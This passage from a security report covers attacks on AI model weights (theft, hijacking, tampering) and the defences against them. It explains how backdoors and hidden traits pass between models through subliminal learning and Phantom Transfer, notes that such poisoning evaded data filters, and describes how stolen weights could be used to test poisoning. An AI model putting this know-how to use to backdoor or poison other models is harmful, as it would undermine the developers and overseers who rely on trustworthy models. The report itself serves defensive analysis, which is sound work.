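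An owner could plant a backdoor in its AI's weights as a trap for thieves, much as the CIA passed flawed weapon designs to Iran. There seems to be no public case of this. It would be risky if the owner runs the same file, because a thief who found the trigger could use it against the owner's copies. A safer trap would be a corrupted decoy file that the owner never runs.

Even a suspected trap could make stolen weights less useful. If a thief thinks there is a 20% chance that all its stolen copies will fail together, running more of them won't reduce that risk. The thief might still use them for research, where it can check the results, but hesitate to rely on them in a conflict.

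### Can stolen weights help corrupt the owner's next model?

The main reason to think so is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that seems unrelated to it. In the original experiment, Cloud and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. When they trained another copy of the model on those numbers alone, it also came to prefer owls.

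The two models had to come from the same base model, the network that a developer trains further to make finished versions. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues note in *Beyond Owls* (2026) that the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. They saw the same limit when they tried to teach a Nemotron model to count letters by training it on a Qwen model's answers. The Nemotron model scored 9.8% before training and 9.5% after.

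Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Telling a model to love an animal shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A second model trained to write similar numbers learns much the same shift, and so picks up the preference. If the two models have different bases, they represent ideas differently, so the numbers don't pass on the preference. When Blank and colleagues removed the shift from the first model while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the effect on the second model disappeared.

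Dubiński and colleagues showed that a backdoor can also pass between models this way. They trained a model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then trained other copies of the same base model on number sequences the first model had written. The new models answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names, compared with 95.5% for the original model. Both rates were 0% for prompts with male names.

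Those students learned from the original model's probabilities for each possible next number. An attacker who plants text in someone else's training data normally can't supply these probabilities. When Dubiński and colleagues trained students on the numbers alone, they needed 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000, and the rate of French answers peaked at 17%.

The effect may also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only when they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and not when they trained all of a model's weights. It also depended on using the same background instructions in training and testing. In one test, a model named wolves 50.4% of the time with its training instructions, 12.9% without them and 8.9% before training. An owner that trains its next model differently might therefore avoid this attack without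 knowing about it.

None of these experiments involved stolen weights. Banerjee comes closest, arguing that an attacker could pass on hidden behaviour if a lab trained on data from a compromised version of its own model. This report's inference is that a thief could use stolen weights to make that version. The attack would work only if the lab built its next model from the same base, trained it on the thief's data, and used a training method that lets the behaviour transfer.

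The thief might not need the weights. In the owl experiment, an instruction was enough to give the first model its preference, so anyone with an account could try the same with the owner's public model. But stealing the weights would let the thief use an unreleased model, train it to do things it would normally refuse, and work without the owner seeing. Perhaps most usefully, the thief could test the attack by training a stolen copy on the poisoned data before trying it on the owner.

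Phantom Transfer also gives attackers less reason to steal weights, because it works between different base models. Draganov and colleagues told one model to love a chosen subject and give short answers to ordinary questions. They removed every answer that seemed to refer to the subject, then trained other models on the rest. After training on answers from a Gemma model told to love Ronald Reagan, a Qwen model mentioned Reagan in 96% of its answers about its favourites, a Llama model in 74% and a newer Gemma model in only 6%. Models trained on clean data never mentioned him.

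The attack survived 11 defences that work on the training data. One used a model, given exact details of the attack, to filter out the poisoned answers, and another used a model to rewrite every answer. But the attack's success depended on the share of data that was poisoned, and most of the experiments used only poisoned answers. A rival would rarely control that much of an owner's data. Tests of the finished models also sometimes revealed the attack.

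Banerjee and Aarne wrote in June 2026 that they knew of no technique for detecting subliminal learning or Phantom Transfer. Since then, *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) has presented STIFLE, a method that identifies and prevents subliminal learning without making the model worse at its task. That further weakens the case for this route, but the experiments used traits such as a liking for whales, not backdoors built by someone trying to defeat the method.

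As described earlier, an attacker can also search stolen weights for inputs that make the model misbehave, or replace the owner's file with an altered one. These simpler uses don't rely on a subtle effect in training, so both are better supported than subliminal learning. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) reports that attacks developed with access to a model's weights can outperform the best attacks developed without it.

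### Which defence stops which attack?

No single defence works well against all three attacks.

| Defence | Against theft | Against hijacking | Against tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Slow copying over the network | Limit what captured copies can send out | Don't help |
| Forensic watermarks | Help trace a stolen file | Don't help | Don't help much |
| Hardware-bound keys | Make a copied file useless elsewhere | Stop outsiders posing as the owner's copies | Can stop machines from loading unapproved files |
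| Credential recall | Comes too late once the file is gone | Cuts captured copies off from accounts and tools | Doesn't repair the model |
| Full resets | Don't recover the file | Remove the hijacker if the owner also closes the way in | Work only from a clean copy |
| Signed weights | Don't help | Don't help if the captured copy is unaltered | Reveal changes made after signing |
| Training records | Don't help | Don't help | Help trace poison and find a clean version |
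| Independently trained backup models | Limit the use of flaws found in a stolen copy | Can keep working if they use separate channels | Can replace or check a corrupted model |

Limits on outgoing data work best when the weights sit on a server that sends out very little. Brown and colleagues suggest running the language model on separate servers from those that make images, audio and video. In the earlier calculation, stealing the compressed weights would take 188 days through text alone, but seven minutes if the same server also sent out the other media. The limits don't stop someone who can carry the weights out on a drive.

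Brown and colleagues also tested a defence that regularly rearranges the weights without changing how the model behaves, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. But an attacker can use standard mathematics to put the pieces into a common form. Recovering a single layer this way took little computing power, though recovering a whole model seemed much harder.

A hardware-bound key is stored in a chip that doesn't release it. If the weights are encrypted and only the chip can unlock them, a thief who copies the file can't run it elsewhere. *MirageNet* (2026) explains that the thief then has to query the running model and train an imitation of it, a process called distillation. Hiding only some of the weights is much weaker, because the thief may be able to find the hidden ones and recover them.

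A digital signature lets a machine check that a weights file is exactly the one the developer approved. Banerjee and Aarne recommend repeating this check while the model is in use and requiring several people to approve each new version. The check is much harder during training, because the weights keep changing and there is no fixed version to compare them with.

Even excellent filters don't remove the need for training records. If a backdoor needs 250 poisoned documents to get past a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, the attacker would have to plant about 287 million tokens, by Banerjee and Aarne's calculation. That is only 0.00029% of the training data for a very large model. Records can help the owner find the source of the poison afterwards. They should include which model wrote each piece of synthetic data, since subliminal learning works best when a model trains on its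 own outputs. But recording every change to the weights during training would take an enormous amount of storage.

Banerjee and Aarne also suggest that governments buy models from several developers and use them to check each other's work.

### Permissive action links

By the early 1960s, the United States kept many nuclear weapons at allied bases in Europe, where another country's soldiers or a terrorist group might have seized one. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered the government to fit these weapons with permissive action links, which are locks that stop anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. The first links were fairly simple combination locks. Later versions are electronic, sit deep inside the weapon and can disable it after too many wrong codes.

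A good lock keeps a captor from using the weapon, but it doesn't return the weapon to its owner. To get round the lock, the captor would have to take the weapon apart, and might ruin it in the process. The captor could still use the nuclear material to build another bomb, but that would take time and skill.

With such a lock, hijacking copies would have nearly the same effect as destroying them. In the earlier square-law example, an attacker that hijacked 20 locked copies would finish with 60 units instead of 89, but the owner would still lose those 20 copies.

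Locks can also prevent the owner from retaliating. Britain's Trident submarines can fire without receiving a code, so a crew could still retaliate after an attack had destroyed the government. Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer, wrote that the Air Force once set the unlock codes for Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that the lock wouldn't delay a launch. The Air Force denies this.

### What would a lock for software require?

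A nuclear weapon is a single object, so a captor that enters too many wrong codes may lose the use of it. A captor with a software file can make many copies and try a different code on each, or delete the part of the program that checks the code. A useful lock would therefore have to make the model itself depend on the code to work properly.

*SpanKey* (2026) describes a network that works properly only when other software feeds a secret signal into its layers. Without the signal, it rejected 99.2% of inputs, but the test covered only the simplest attack, on a network that sorts inputs into categories. A thief might be able to retrain such a model to work without the signal. Brown and colleagues repaired heavily compressed weights with only about 0.01% of the amount of data used in the original training, so damage to a model may take little data to undo.

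Keeping the key in hardware is probably more secure. The chip would have to unlock the weights without revealing them, limit the number of attempts, and refuse to run altered software. Refusing altered software would also stop a hijacker from running its own model on captured processors. Brown and colleagues note that some NVIDIA chips already check that their software is authorised, although not every server uses this feature.

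These measures don't stop a hijacker that captures a running copy, because the owner has already unlocked it. To limit this, the copy would need to renew its permission regularly. If the owner notices a hijacking immediately and stops renewing the permission, the hijacker can keep using the copy for an average of 30 minutes with hour-long permissions, or three and a half days with week-long ones.

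Short permissions make it easier for an attacker to disable the whole force. If permissions last an hour, cutting off the owner's communications for an hour stops all 100 copies. With week-long permissions, every copy would keep working through a short blackout. An owner that needs ten copies to retaliate could give most of its copies short permissions and keep perhaps 20 in reserve with long ones. A hijacker would then have a strong reason to target the reserve.

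A simpler defence would lock the agent's credentials instead of its weights. An agent that can't open accounts, sign orders or use tools may be almost worthless to a hijacker, even if it can still think and write. Locking the credentials wouldn't help against a thief that runs the stolen weights on its own machines with its own accounts.

### When defences conflict

Spare copies of the weights help the owner recover from an attack, but each copy is another target for thieves. Suppose each storage site independently has a 10% chance per year of losing its copy and a 2% chance of having it copied by a thief.

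| Sites | Chance of losing every copy | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| 10 | One in 10 billion | 18.3% |

On these numbers, going from one site to three is probably worthwhile, but going from three to ten adds much more risk of theft than protection against loss. The owner can encrypt the spares and keep the keys elsewhere, but it then has to protect the keys from both theft and loss, because the spares are useless without them.

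Remote recall lets the owner stop captured copies, but a hijacker that seizes the recall channel might use it to take over the whole force. The channel is safer if it can only stop copies, not give them new orders. A hijacker could then disable the copies but not use them, though that would still be disastrous for an owner relying on them to retaliate.

Requiring two of three people to approve a recall also helps. Suppose each person has a 10% chance of having their key stolen and a 10% chance of being unreachable. With a single keyholder, the risks of a false recall and of being unable to recall the copies are both 10%. With two approvals out of three, both fall to 2.8%, as long as the failures are independent. If all three people use the same compromised software, the extra approvals add little. Van Dijk and colleagues advise designers to assume that attackers will repeatedly gain complete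 control of a system, including its secret keys.

Frequent updates fix known flaws and make slow theft less worthwhile, but each one gives an attacker a chance to insert a corrupted file. If each update has a 0.5% chance of containing one, the chance of at least one a year is about 6% with monthly updates and 23% with weekly ones. The owner can try each update on ten copies before installing it on the other 90. This should reveal a fault that is always active, but a backdoor might stay hidden until all 100 copies have it. Keeping some copies on the old version protects them from the new backdoor but leaves their known flaws unfixed.

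Watermarks can complicate the check for altered files. If each site's copy contains a different message, a single approved fingerprint won't match them all. The owner can solve this by signing each marked copy separately, but anyone who can add marks and sign the results could also add a backdoor.

A reset from a corrupted master copy restores the corruption. A signature doesn't help if the tampering happened before the developer signed the file, because it only proves that nobody has changed the file since.

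The owner of a poisoned model can restore an older version but may not know how far back to go. Suppose an attacker poisoned the model at some point in the past year, with every week equally likely. A version from 13 weeks ago has a 25% chance of being clean, and the owner would have to go back 47 weeks to be about 90% sure. If that old model is half as effective as the current one, 100 copies of it are as strong under the square law as about 71 current copies. Training records that show when the poison arrived could let the owner restore a much newer version.

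A backup model from another developer could save the owner from having to search for a clean version. But its training data needs to be independent too, because a backup that learned from the corrupted model's outputs may have picked up the same hidden behaviour.
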